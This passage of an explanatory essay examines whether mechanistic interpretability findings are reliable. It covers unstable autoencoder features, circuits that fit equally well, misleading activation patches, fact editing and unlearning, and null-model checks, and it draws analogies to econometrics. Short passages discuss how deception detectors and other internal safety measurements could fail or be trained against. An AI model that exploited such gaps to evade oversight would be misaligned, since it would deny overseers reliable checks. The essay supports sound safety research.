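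The 30% figure doesn't apply to all autoencoders. Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94% of features between dictionaries of the same size. They used an older type of autoencoder, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more consistent. But Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as dictionaries grew, so training a bigger autoencoder is unlikely to produce a definitive list of features.

### Unstable features in a stable space

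Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

The unstable features mattered much less to the network's predictions. Unstable features are active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to how well the activations were reconstructed and the next word was predicted. Unstable features tended to respond to details such as punctuation and word fragments, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and meanings.

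Together, the unstable features from one run spanned nearly the same subspace, or part of the activation space, as those from another. Similarly, two people can describe positions on the same flat map with different coordinates, one using north and east and the other using the directions of two roads. The data may identify the subspace without identifying the separate features in it, just as the hospital's records identify the sum of the drug coefficients but not each one.

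To show that this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty of these features pointed in all directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane had only about a one-in-four chance of reappearing in another run. This demonstrates a possible cause, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

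Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but the share levelled off at about 8%. An older type of autoencoder had less than 1% unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Combining the most reproducible features from many runs produced a more stable dictionary that reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one.

These findings make seed dependence less worrying for someone who wants a broad picture of a model. They are less reassuring about rare dangers, because the tests measured average performance on ordinary text, where a feature that matters only for a few unusual requests would hardly affect the score. The unstable features are also the less frequent ones, and the experiments don't show whether any of them would matter for such requests.

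### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Someone who only wants to predict a model's behaviour may not care which of several explanations is true. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Rival explanations of a network are similarly harmless only if they also agree on untested inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which favours judging explanations by their usefulness, warns that explanations that fit equally well can diverge on new data.

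Controlling a network requires more than predicting what it will do, because control depends on what happens when someone changes the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) says that a key virtue of explanations that describe mechanisms is that they support such interventions. More than one explanation can meet this standard. If patching one group of neurons reliably changes an answer, a developer can use that group to control the answer, even if patching another group would also work.

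Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about patching. Makelov and colleagues warned that patching a direction can activate a dormant pathway and so misrepresent how the network normally reaches its answer. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the explanation still allowed researchers to predict and manipulate the network. Both points can be true, because an explanation that lets researchers control a network may still misdescribe how it works when left undisturbed.

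Preventing a behaviour is harder than causing it. If either of two groups of neurons is enough to produce a dangerous answer, a developer who finds one of them can trigger the answer but can't stop it by disabling that group. An explanation that mentions only one group would be accurate but would give the developer a false sense of control.

Ruling out a hidden mechanism is the most demanding use. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to check claims such as "a model will never lie". They argue that this seems to assume a unique, objective set of features. If the set changes with the random seed, not finding a lying feature in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model has no mechanism for lying.

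Even here, a unique explanation may not be necessary. The hospital can promise that one unit of both drugs will raise the score by 2 points, because every equation that fits its records gives this result. An auditor could likewise rely on a safety claim that is true under every explanation that passes the tests. But the auditor would have to check the claim against all of them, and Méloux and colleagues could list them only for tiny networks. The proofs by Gross and colleagues, described earlier, avoid this problem by assuming the worst about whatever an explanation leaves out, but the resulting guarantees are weak.

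Even a unique explanation would not show that a model is safe. A researcher might find the only circuit that accounts for a model's honest answers on one set of prompts, but a different mechanism could still produce deceptive answers on other prompts.

Stricter criteria could reduce the number of explanations that fit. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one, and they doubt that researchers should reject an explanation just because it has one more component than its rival. They suggest requiring explanations to account for the parts of the network they exclude, or to pass several kinds of test. Some ambiguity would remain, because the same circuit can have both a detailed description and a coarse one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that researchers have to fix the level of detail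 before comparing explanations. If they can choose any level that makes two explanations match, all networks with the same outputs count as having the same explanation.

### One set of weights, several descriptions

An auditor has the exact weights that the computer will run, and these determine what the network will do with any input or after any intervention. This is true even though training could have produced other weights, and different weights can compute exactly the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer along with all their connections only changes the order of the numbers in the file. Ambiguity arises when the auditor tries to summarise the network's behaviour in a few words or features, because the weights don't determine which summary to choose.

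A published regression's predictions are just as definite. If the hospital's equation has coefficients of 5 and −3, an auditor knows that it predicts an improvement of 5 points from a unit of drug 1 alone. The uncertainty is about how patients would actually respond, and the hospital can't resolve it without treating some of them differently. Researchers who study age, period and cohort can't resolve their uncertainty by collecting more data of the same kind. A network is itself the object of study, so a researcher who finds two neurons whose activations always rise and fall together can overwrite one and see what happens.

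Intervening on a network removes much of the ambiguity that collinearity causes in regression, but some ambiguity about components remains. If either of two groups of neurons can produce an answer on its own, the experiment will show that both work, and the correct description has to include both. An intervention may also put the network into a state it never reaches on its own, as in the dispute about dormant pathways.

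Such states can still matter for safety, because people may find inputs that produce them. Suppose two neurons have the same activation on every prompt in an audit, and the next layer multiplies their activations by 5 and −3 and adds the results. A report that the pair "contributes 2 per unit" would be correct for all of those prompts. If someone then writes a prompt that activates only the first neuron, the contribution will be 5 per unit. The auditor could have learned this from the weights, but would have had to examine them even after the report had passed every test.

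## Relationships that change when someone acts on them

An auditor may read a coefficient correctly and know that no other value fits the data, yet find that it is wrong once someone bases a decision on it. The economist Robert Lucas explained how this happens in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), an essay about the large systems of equations that governments used to compare policies.

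### Lucas's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The equations summarise people's decisions, such as how many workers to hire or what wage to accept.
2. People base these decisions partly on what they expect to happen.
3. What they expect depends on the policy in force.
4. A new policy therefore changes the coefficients, and estimates made under the old policy can't predict its effects.

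Suppose that in some economy

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in percent. When prices rise faster than workers expected when they agreed their wages, labour becomes cheaper for firms, which then hire more. For years inflation has varied unpredictably around 2%, so everyone expects 2%. An economist without data on expectations fits

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

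where the 6 is 5 plus half of the expected 2%. The equation fits, and it implies that 6% inflation would bring unemployment down to 3%. A government that tries this gets 3% at first. Once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5% and the constant in the fitted equation becomes 8. If the government then cuts inflation to 2% before expectations adjust, unemployment rises to 7%.

Expected inflation is an omitted variable here, but adding it to the regression wouldn't have helped, because it stayed at 2% throughout the old data. Lucas accepted that such equations could forecast well in the short run, but he objected to using them to choose between policies.

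### Inflation and unemployment before and after 1970

His best-known case was the Phillips curve, named after A. W. Phillips, who reported in 1958 that British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for US prices. They suggested that stable prices would require unemployment of 5% to 6%, and that 3% unemployment would come with inflation of 4% to 5% a year. They also warned that the curve might shift.

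Official US figures followed the curve in the 1960s and then left it:

| Year | Unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| 1965 | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 1975 | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| 1980 | 7.1% | 13.5% |

A straight line fitted to annual inflation against unemployment for 1961 to 1969 has a slope of −1.2, so each extra percentage point of unemployment went with 1.2 points less inflation. For 1970 to 1980 the slope is +0.7.

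Changed expectations are one of several possible reasons. Oil prices jumped in 1973 and again in 1979, which raised inflation and unemployment together. A line through eleven points is also a rough estimate. The better evidence for Lucas's view is that Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had predicted in the late 1960s that the trade-off would disappear once people came to expect inflation.

### Whether deeper parameters stayed the same

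In the invented economy, the 5 and the 0.5 in the original equation never change. Lucas's followers concluded that economists should estimate "deep" parameters like these, which describe people's preferences and firms' technology, and should model expectations separately. A policy change would then alter the expectations but not the parameters.

The evidence that these parameters are stable is mixed. In *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models*, Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer (2003) found that some models with explicit expectations were less stable than older models without them. In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez (2007) let the parameters of a model with explicit expectations drift over time. The parameters describing how firms set prices moved with inflation, so these supposedly deep parameters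 seemed to depend on policy too.

The older equations also held up better than Lucas's argument might suggest. Glenn Rudebusch (2005), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, concluded that this didn't refute Lucas, because past changes in US monetary policy may have been too small to move the coefficients detectably. The fitted equation doesn't show how far a coefficient will move, so that has to be tested empirically.

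### Three ways to change a network

People can act on a claim about a network's components in three ways. An intervention on an activation lasts for one run and does not change the weights. An edit permanently changes a few chosen weights. Further training can change all the weights, and no researcher chooses the individual changes.

The Phillips curve shifted because people anticipated inflation. Most of the changes in networks described below happen without anticipation. A patch can mislead a researcher even in a network with three hidden units, which cannot anticipate anything, and training changes a component by adjusting its weights. A model that reasoned about its own training would be closer to Lucas's case.

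Modelling expectations therefore does not help much with networks, but researchers can make the change in a copy of the network and measure it again before anyone relies on the result.

### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

The warning about dormant pathways in the previous section came from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Their smallest example has one input, x, three hidden units and one output:

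hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only the third unit carries the signal to the output. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is zero for every input.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on an input of 1 and patches in activations from a run on an input of 5. Patching the third unit changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. The researcher could instead patch along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The two runs differ by 4 in the first unit and by 0 in the second, and the patch spreads this difference evenly, adding 2 to each. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

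The output is right even though the third unit still holds 1. Someone who looked only at outputs might conclude that the network stores its input in the first two units. Replacing both units completely would show that this is wrong, because the units would then hold (5, 0, 1) and the output would stay at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the "John and Mary" sentences. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen answer. They applied it to a layer of neurons that earlier researchers had found unimportant for this task. Patching along the learned direction removed 46.7% of the correct name's lead over the other name, while patching the whole layer increased the lead by 8%. When they dropped the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the patch removed only 13.5% of the lead.

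Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They apply the last of these tests to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees is the real carrier. After they drop the part that the output ignores, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct unit too.

That figure applies only if the researcher leaves the direction shortened. If the researcher rescales it to length one, the output is 5 again, but the same is then true of the misleading direction. Either way, the test doesn't single out the dormant pathway in this network.

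Wu and colleagues also note that the learned direction in GPT-2 changed which name the model gave the higher probability in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such counts are too strict a test, because several components often contribute to the same task and three patches of this size would together reverse the answer.

### How often patches mislead

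The dispute did not settle how common the problem is. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three popular kinds of intervention regularly produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it misleads researchers if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive.

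To tell these cases apart, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*). The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers didn't change. Switching a pathway off then showed which successful patches had depended on it.

One task was to continue phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When distributed alignment search ran on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes on this task relied mostly on that pathway. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B. The distance between a patched activation and natural ones did little to help identify these cases. On the pronoun task, patches that used a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural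 activations than genuine patches did.

The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. Liu and Chen forced later neurons back into their normal ranges and checked whether the answer stayed the same. At most 0.8% of successes with standard methods looked suspicious. But when they barred the search from the most obvious directions, about 30% of the successes on the verb task looked suspicious in Qwen2.5-7B (49 of 154 in one set of runs), though none of 2,232 did in Pythia-6.9B.

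The check caught 80% to 94% of the planted cases in which single neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of neurons was unusual. The low rates in ordinary models are therefore little evidence about pathways in which only the combination is unusual.

Learned directions can also exaggerate an effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares them with patching the whole activation vector at the same place, which involves no training. On a movie-review task in a small Qwen model, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as the whole vector did.

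Patching part of a vector can have a larger effect than patching all of it because, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the whole effect, and some of them can be negative. In the three-unit network, patching the third unit raises the output by 4, and so does patching the equal mix of the first two. Patching the remaining direction, the first unit minus the second, lowers it by 4. These effects add up to 4, the same as the effect of replacing all three units. A training objective that rewards larger effects favours parts whose effects the rest of the vector would normally cancel. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the whole vector's effect, most of the excess disappeared.

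They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole vector beside the effect of patching each learned direction. This comparison would have flagged the GPT-2 layer, where patching the direction scored 46.7% and patching the whole layer scored −8%. It would not prove that a direction is genuine, because in the three-unit network the misleading patch and the complete patch both give 5.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should state such assumptions openly, as econometricians do when they make causal claims. Their list includes "pathway exclusivity", the assumption that a patch activates no dormant circuit. None of the ten papers they audited had a section dedicated to assumptions of this kind. A larger audit of 30 papers gave the same result, but its coders worked only from abstracts and basic details such as titles.

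### Where a fact appears and where editing works

A common way to correct a single fact without retraining a model is to find where the network stores the fact and edit the weights there. Researchers look for the location with causal tracing. They add random noise to the subject of a sentence, restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers, and measure how far the probability of the right answer recovers. In one example, noise on "The Space Needle" lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%.

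Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing shows where to edit. Using the editing method ROME, they replaced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already gave correctly with false ones. At layer 6, the method's usual target, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

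ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects failure at the last layer. The practical conclusion still holds, because an edit that works at almost any layer can't confirm that the fact was stored at the layer the researcher edited.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to making a small edit to the weights. An edit can therefore also work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

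Later studies suggest that tracing is better at finding a general region than a particular layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the sentence was worded. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied both models that fill in hidden words in stages and ordinary models that write from left to right. Averaged over many facts, tracing results pointed to the early and middle layers in both types. Editing worked best in a range that overlapped with these layers but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers to edit by trying them.

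Other researchers think the problem is causal tracing rather than localisation in general. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that tracing tends to select the parts of a model that turn a retrieved fact into an answer, and that edits last better when they target the parts that retrieve the fact. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that locating individual neurons produces better edits than earlier methods based on tracing.

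Knowing where a fact is stored may matter more for erasing it than for overriding it. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) trained models to memorise personal details of invented people, and confined each group's details to a known, randomly chosen set of weights. It then applied existing removal methods and scored how well their changes picked out those weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of these methods scored 0.515, while a method that was told where the addresses were stored scored 0.915. The first method still suppressed the addresses almost as well as the second.

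The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues trained the models a little more on other people's details. Fewer of the deleted addresses came back in the model edited at the known location. For numerical details, such as phone numbers, the two methods were equally resistant to this retraining. They also used different training objectives, so location may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who tries to delete dangerous knowledge and tests only the model's answers could miss knowledge that remains in the weights.

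### Components after further training

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. A description of the model's components that an auditor approved before fine-tuning may no longer apply afterward.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that fine-tuning preserves much of a model's internal structure, but not all of it. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used a fixed set of sparse autoencoders, trained before the fine-tuning, to measure what changed afterwards. The overall geometry of the activations looked much the same, but some features changed, including features for computer code, which fine-tuning disrupted even when the new task involved no programming. Autoencoders trained beforehand can register changes in old features, but they don't include any features that fine-tuning creates.

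*Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) compared circuits in Mistral-7B before and after fine-tuning on four standard tasks, including the "John and Mary" one. The circuits found in the original model did not predict how the mechanism would shift. A method designed to predict the effects of fine-tuning came closer to the final circuits. The fine-tuning used the same tasks the circuits perform, so the shift may be larger than an unrelated update would cause. The final circuits also came from an approximate search, so part of the mismatch could be the variation between equivalent circuits described in the previous section.

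Neither study followed a component that someone was relying on for safety, such as a direction used to detect deception. The disrupted code features suggest that fine-tuning could also disrupt such a detector, and a developer who fine-tunes a model on customer service would have no obvious reason to recheck it. Deliberately training a network against an internal measurement can also make that measurement unreliable. A claim about a component therefore needs to be tested on the version of the model that people will actually use, even if it passed the same test before the update.

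## The analyst's choices and findings from random networks

A published regression shows the equation an analyst reported, but not how many others the analyst tried first. Suppose an analyst tests 20 useless inputs, one at a time, with a test that wrongly finds an effect 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one apparent effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An auditor who sees only the successful equation can't tell from its numbers that it was the best of 20 attempts.

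### Specification searches

In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) described colleagues fitting "many, perhaps thousands, of statistical models" and reporting the ones they liked, which economists call a specification search. He thought they often meant well. But the usual formulas for uncertainty assume that the analyst already knows the right model, so they aren't valid for a model picked by looking at the results.

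Leamer also separated two kinds of uncertainty. If S is the variance that comes from having a limited sample, and M is the variance that comes from possible flaws in the model, such as an omitted variable, then

total variance = S + M

More data reduces S but not M. If S is 4 and M is 1, the total is 5. Using 100 times as much data cuts S to 0.04, but the total only to 1.04. A conventional standard error covers only S. The data contain no information about M, so the analyst has to judge how large it might be.

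Leamer compared this to asking a roomful of volunteers to measure the width of a coin with rulers. Adding three more rooms of volunteers would halve the standard error, but buying a micrometer would be more sensible. For an economist, the equivalent of a micrometer is a different kind of evidence, with flaws unrelated to those of the first. If two studies have unrelated flaws and the same M, averaging them cuts M in half.

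### Many teams with the same data

Outsiders seldom see a specification search, but they can see how much an analyst's choices matter by comparing teams that answer the same question with the same data. In a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89, or slightly lower odds of a red card for those players, to 2.93, or almost three times the odds. The median was 1.31. Twenty of the teams found a statistically significant effect.

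Nate Breznau and colleagues later asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams produced more than 1,200 estimates. About 58% were indistinguishable from zero, 25% were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Breznau and colleagues recorded the teams' decisions in detail, but these explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates.

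Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tried to find out which choices cause such disagreement. They recruited 146 teams to study DACA, a US programme that lets some people who arrived illegally as children stay and work. Each team estimated how much the programme changed eligible people's chance of working full-time, and did so three times under increasingly strict rules:

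| What the organisers fixed | Range of the middle half of estimates | Range of the middle half of sample sizes |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the source of data | 3.1 percentage points | 295,187 people |
| Also the groups to compare | 4.0 percentage points | 29,144 people |
| Also the cleaned dataset | 2.4 percentage points | about 0 |

The estimates spread out in the second round largely because some teams didn't follow the instructions exactly. They came closer together once everyone had the same cleaned data, which suggests that data cleaning matters, although the fall in variance was not statistically significant. Half of the final estimates still lay outside a range of 2.4 points. Some teams reviewed each other's work between rounds, but Huntington-Klein and colleagues found no sign that these reviews or the researchers' experience affected the results.

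Readers would miss many of these decisions. In an earlier study, Huntington-Klein and colleagues (2021) had seven researchers replicate each of two published results. No two replicators reported the same sample size, and many of the choices behind the differences would probably never have appeared in a publication.

### Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year when public debt exceeded 90% of GDP. Politicians cited their work to argue for cutting spending. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, couldn't reproduce the figure from public data, so he asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their working spreadsheet, and they sent it to him.

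One formula stopped five rows too early, so it left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Of the five, only Belgium had high-debt years in the spreadsheet's calculation, and restoring it raised average growth by about 0.3 percentage points. Two other choices affected the result more. Reinhart and Rogoff had omitted some early postwar years, and they had averaged each country's growth before averaging across countries. The omission left New Zealand with a single year of high debt, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, and the averaging gave that year as much weight as Britain's 19 years of high debt, in which growth averaged 2.4%.

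Herndon and his co-authors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, restored the missing data, gave every year equal weight and found average growth of 2.2%. This was still lower than the averages of 3.1% to 4.2% at lower levels of debt. Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the spreadsheet error but defended their weighting. Their weighting has some merit, because giving every year equal weight lets a few countries with long spells of high debt dominate the average.

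Herndon needed the working file to find any of this, and such files are often missing. According to Huntington-Klein and colleagues, even when journals have data-sharing policies, more often than not usable data and code are missing or the files don't reproduce the published results.

### The dead salmon test

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The researchers had tested a very large number of locations without correcting for the number of tests, so a few passed by chance.

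*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes the same check for neural networks. Researchers run their full analysis on a network known to contain no relevant mechanism and see whether they still get an explanation. In the paper's example, a version of BERT with random weights was given 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in its activations correlated, at the usual 5% significance level, with whether the review was favourable. A probe could also predict this to some extent.

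Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The probe, by contrast, probably succeeds because even a random network gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in favourable reviews. Its output then reflects a real property of the sentences, but one that the network did nothing to compute.

The proposed remedy is a test against null models. A researcher calculates a score for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and repeats the whole analysis on B networks with random weights. The p-value, which is small when random networks rarely do as well, is

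p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 4%. The lowest possible p is about 1% with 100 random networks and just under 5% with 20, so the test doesn't need many of them.

This test changed the conclusions of some ordinary probing experiments. With 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer significantly beat 100 random versions of the model. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers significantly beat the random versions. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the words themselves and remains after passing through random layers.

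A third experiment tested whether Pythia-160M represents the locations of places. The random versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for words when they enter the network, but had random weights in later layers. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. The later layers had therefore learned something about geography during training, but a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have greatly overestimated how much.

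### Autoencoders with random parts

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by whether its features make sense to a reader. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this standard on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on each model and on copies with random weights. A language model then labelled 100 features sampled from each autoencoder and used each label to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature.

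In the largest model, the labels worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained network. Heap and colleagues also included a control in which each word got a new random vector every time it appeared. The labels for this control did little better than guessing, which shows that the test could produce a low score.

The random copies seem to have scored well because their features were simple. Most activated on one or a few words, and a label such as "the word 'river'" is easy to write and check. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained network, but not in the random copies. The label scores did not reflect this difference, but it showed up in a measure of how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words.

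*Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread about the finding, reports that several interpretability researchers consider the result valid but think it partly reflects the automatic labelling method. Other experiments had distinguished trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which label scores did so for a one-layer transformer, and another study in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Their own scores for random copies were relatively low in the smaller Pythia models. They claim only that a high average score can't show that autoencoders learn something from training, not that autoencoders learn nothing from it.

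Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, the directions that the decoder assigns to features stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder weights that determine what activates each feature stayed random. A third let the decoder directions move, but only to within about 37 degrees of where they started. The main comparisons were:

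| Test | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Making sense to a labelling model | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Each of these autoencoders still trains whatever parts are free to change, so none is strictly a null model. If a direction has moved 37 degrees, training can account for up to 36% of its squared length. The scores therefore show only that an autoencoder can pass the standard tests without learning its directions freely. This makes passing weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features, but it doesn't show that features from ordinary autoencoders are meaningless.

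Some other tests have worse problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked the reliability of the measures in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for autoencoders. Two measures failed several of the checks at their usual settings, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using those two.

### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts failed explanations into four types. Most of them have a counterpart among the regressions in earlier sections:

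| Failure | In a regression | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result depends on the sample, or on chance | The best of 20 useless inputs | Correlations in a random BERT |
| Misspecification: no explanation of the permitted kind fits well | One effect of teaching aides for two schools where the effects differ | A short list of features that reconstructs activations badly |
| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two drugs that patients always take together | Two groups of neurons, each enough for the answer |
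| Mismatch: the number measures something other than the claim | The smoking coefficient read as a total effect | A probe's accuracy read as proof that the network uses the information |

Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error, and a null model can expose many mismatches. Neither solves non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the most fundamental of the four problems. If two different circuits reproduce a network's answers and no random network has a circuit that does, both pass the null-model test.

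### Circuits that change with the sample and the settings

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits vary, using GPT-2 small and two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on three standard tasks. All three researchers had worked on the earlier project that listed every explanation of a tiny network.

Méloux and colleagues made 100 new sets of prompts by drawing at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit on each. This method, called bootstrapping, estimates how much a result would vary from sample to sample. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56, where 1 would mean identical circuits. It was 0.79 when they generated fresh prompts of the same kind and 0.80 when they reworded the prompts. Bootstrapping may give the lowest figure partly because each new set leaves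 out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, so the search has fewer distinct prompts to use.

The settings of the search could matter even more. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence with a later year than the one it mentions. For the Llama model trained to follow instructions, one combination of settings produced a circuit with 28 connections. Méloux and colleagues then took replacement activations from altered prompts instead of using averages, and combined the scores for different prompts with a median instead of a sum. The new circuit had 10 connections and shared only three with the first, an overlap of 0.086 (3 of 35 distinct connections). The two circuits matched the full network about equally well, each giving a different answer from it on about 20% of prompts.

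Their lowest figure, 0.071, is less informative. It comes from the "John and Mary" task, where the two circuits shared one connection out of 14. Both circuits disagreed with the full network on at least 69% of prompts, so neither explained it well.

Part of the variation is real, because a connection can matter more for one prompt than another. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the average effect. When they used a common, faster approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average effect. Even then, averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the error for a typical connection to about a tenth of its average effect. But a circuit consists of the connections whose effects are above some cut-off, so small errors near the cut-off can change which connections it contains.

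Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers should call a circuit stable only if its average overlap under bootstrapping is above 0.8. The average in their own experiments is well below that. However, the measure gives weak and strong connections equal weight, and they acknowledge that a circuit could have a stable core even if some of its connections change. In the study described earlier, Makou and colleagues found such a core in most of the models they tested.

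### Assumptions that papers leave out

An analyst can also leave out the assumptions that connect a result to a causal claim. In audits published in May 2026, Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on identification assumptions in samples of 10 and 30 papers.

Six of the 10 papers discussed some assumptions elsewhere in the text. None included a test that could have proved an assumption false, though three included partial sensitivity checks. Eight relied at least partly on a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim, without separately explaining why a high score would justify the claim.

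Both audits have weaknesses. Lin and Liu picked the 10 papers deliberately instead of at random, and one person assessed them. The larger audit relied on abstracts, which would rarely mention a section on assumptions even if the paper had one, so its count of zero adds little to the smaller audit's evidence. Its two assessors gave the same rating for disclosure of assumptions in 57% of cases. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

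The audits are better evidence about how papers are organised than about how careful researchers are. Lin and Liu say their argument doesn't depend on how common the problem is. They want authors to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them and explain what would follow if it failed. Under these rules, the researchers who found the "John and Mary" circuit would have had to address the possibility that patching activates a parallel pathway, which other researchers raised a year later.

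### Evidence that the remedies work

Economists routinely state their assumptions, and Lin and Liu accept that they still argue about them, but stating them helps people find the point of disagreement. In the Harvard case, the judge could see that much depended on whether race affected the personal rating. Lin and Liu also found a hint that criticism changes how researchers write. By their stricter count, only two of seven papers on activation patching relied on a score instead of stating their assumptions, compared with all six on sparse autoencoders. They credit published warnings about patching for the difference. The counts are small and cover only what the papers report, not whether their conclusions are right.

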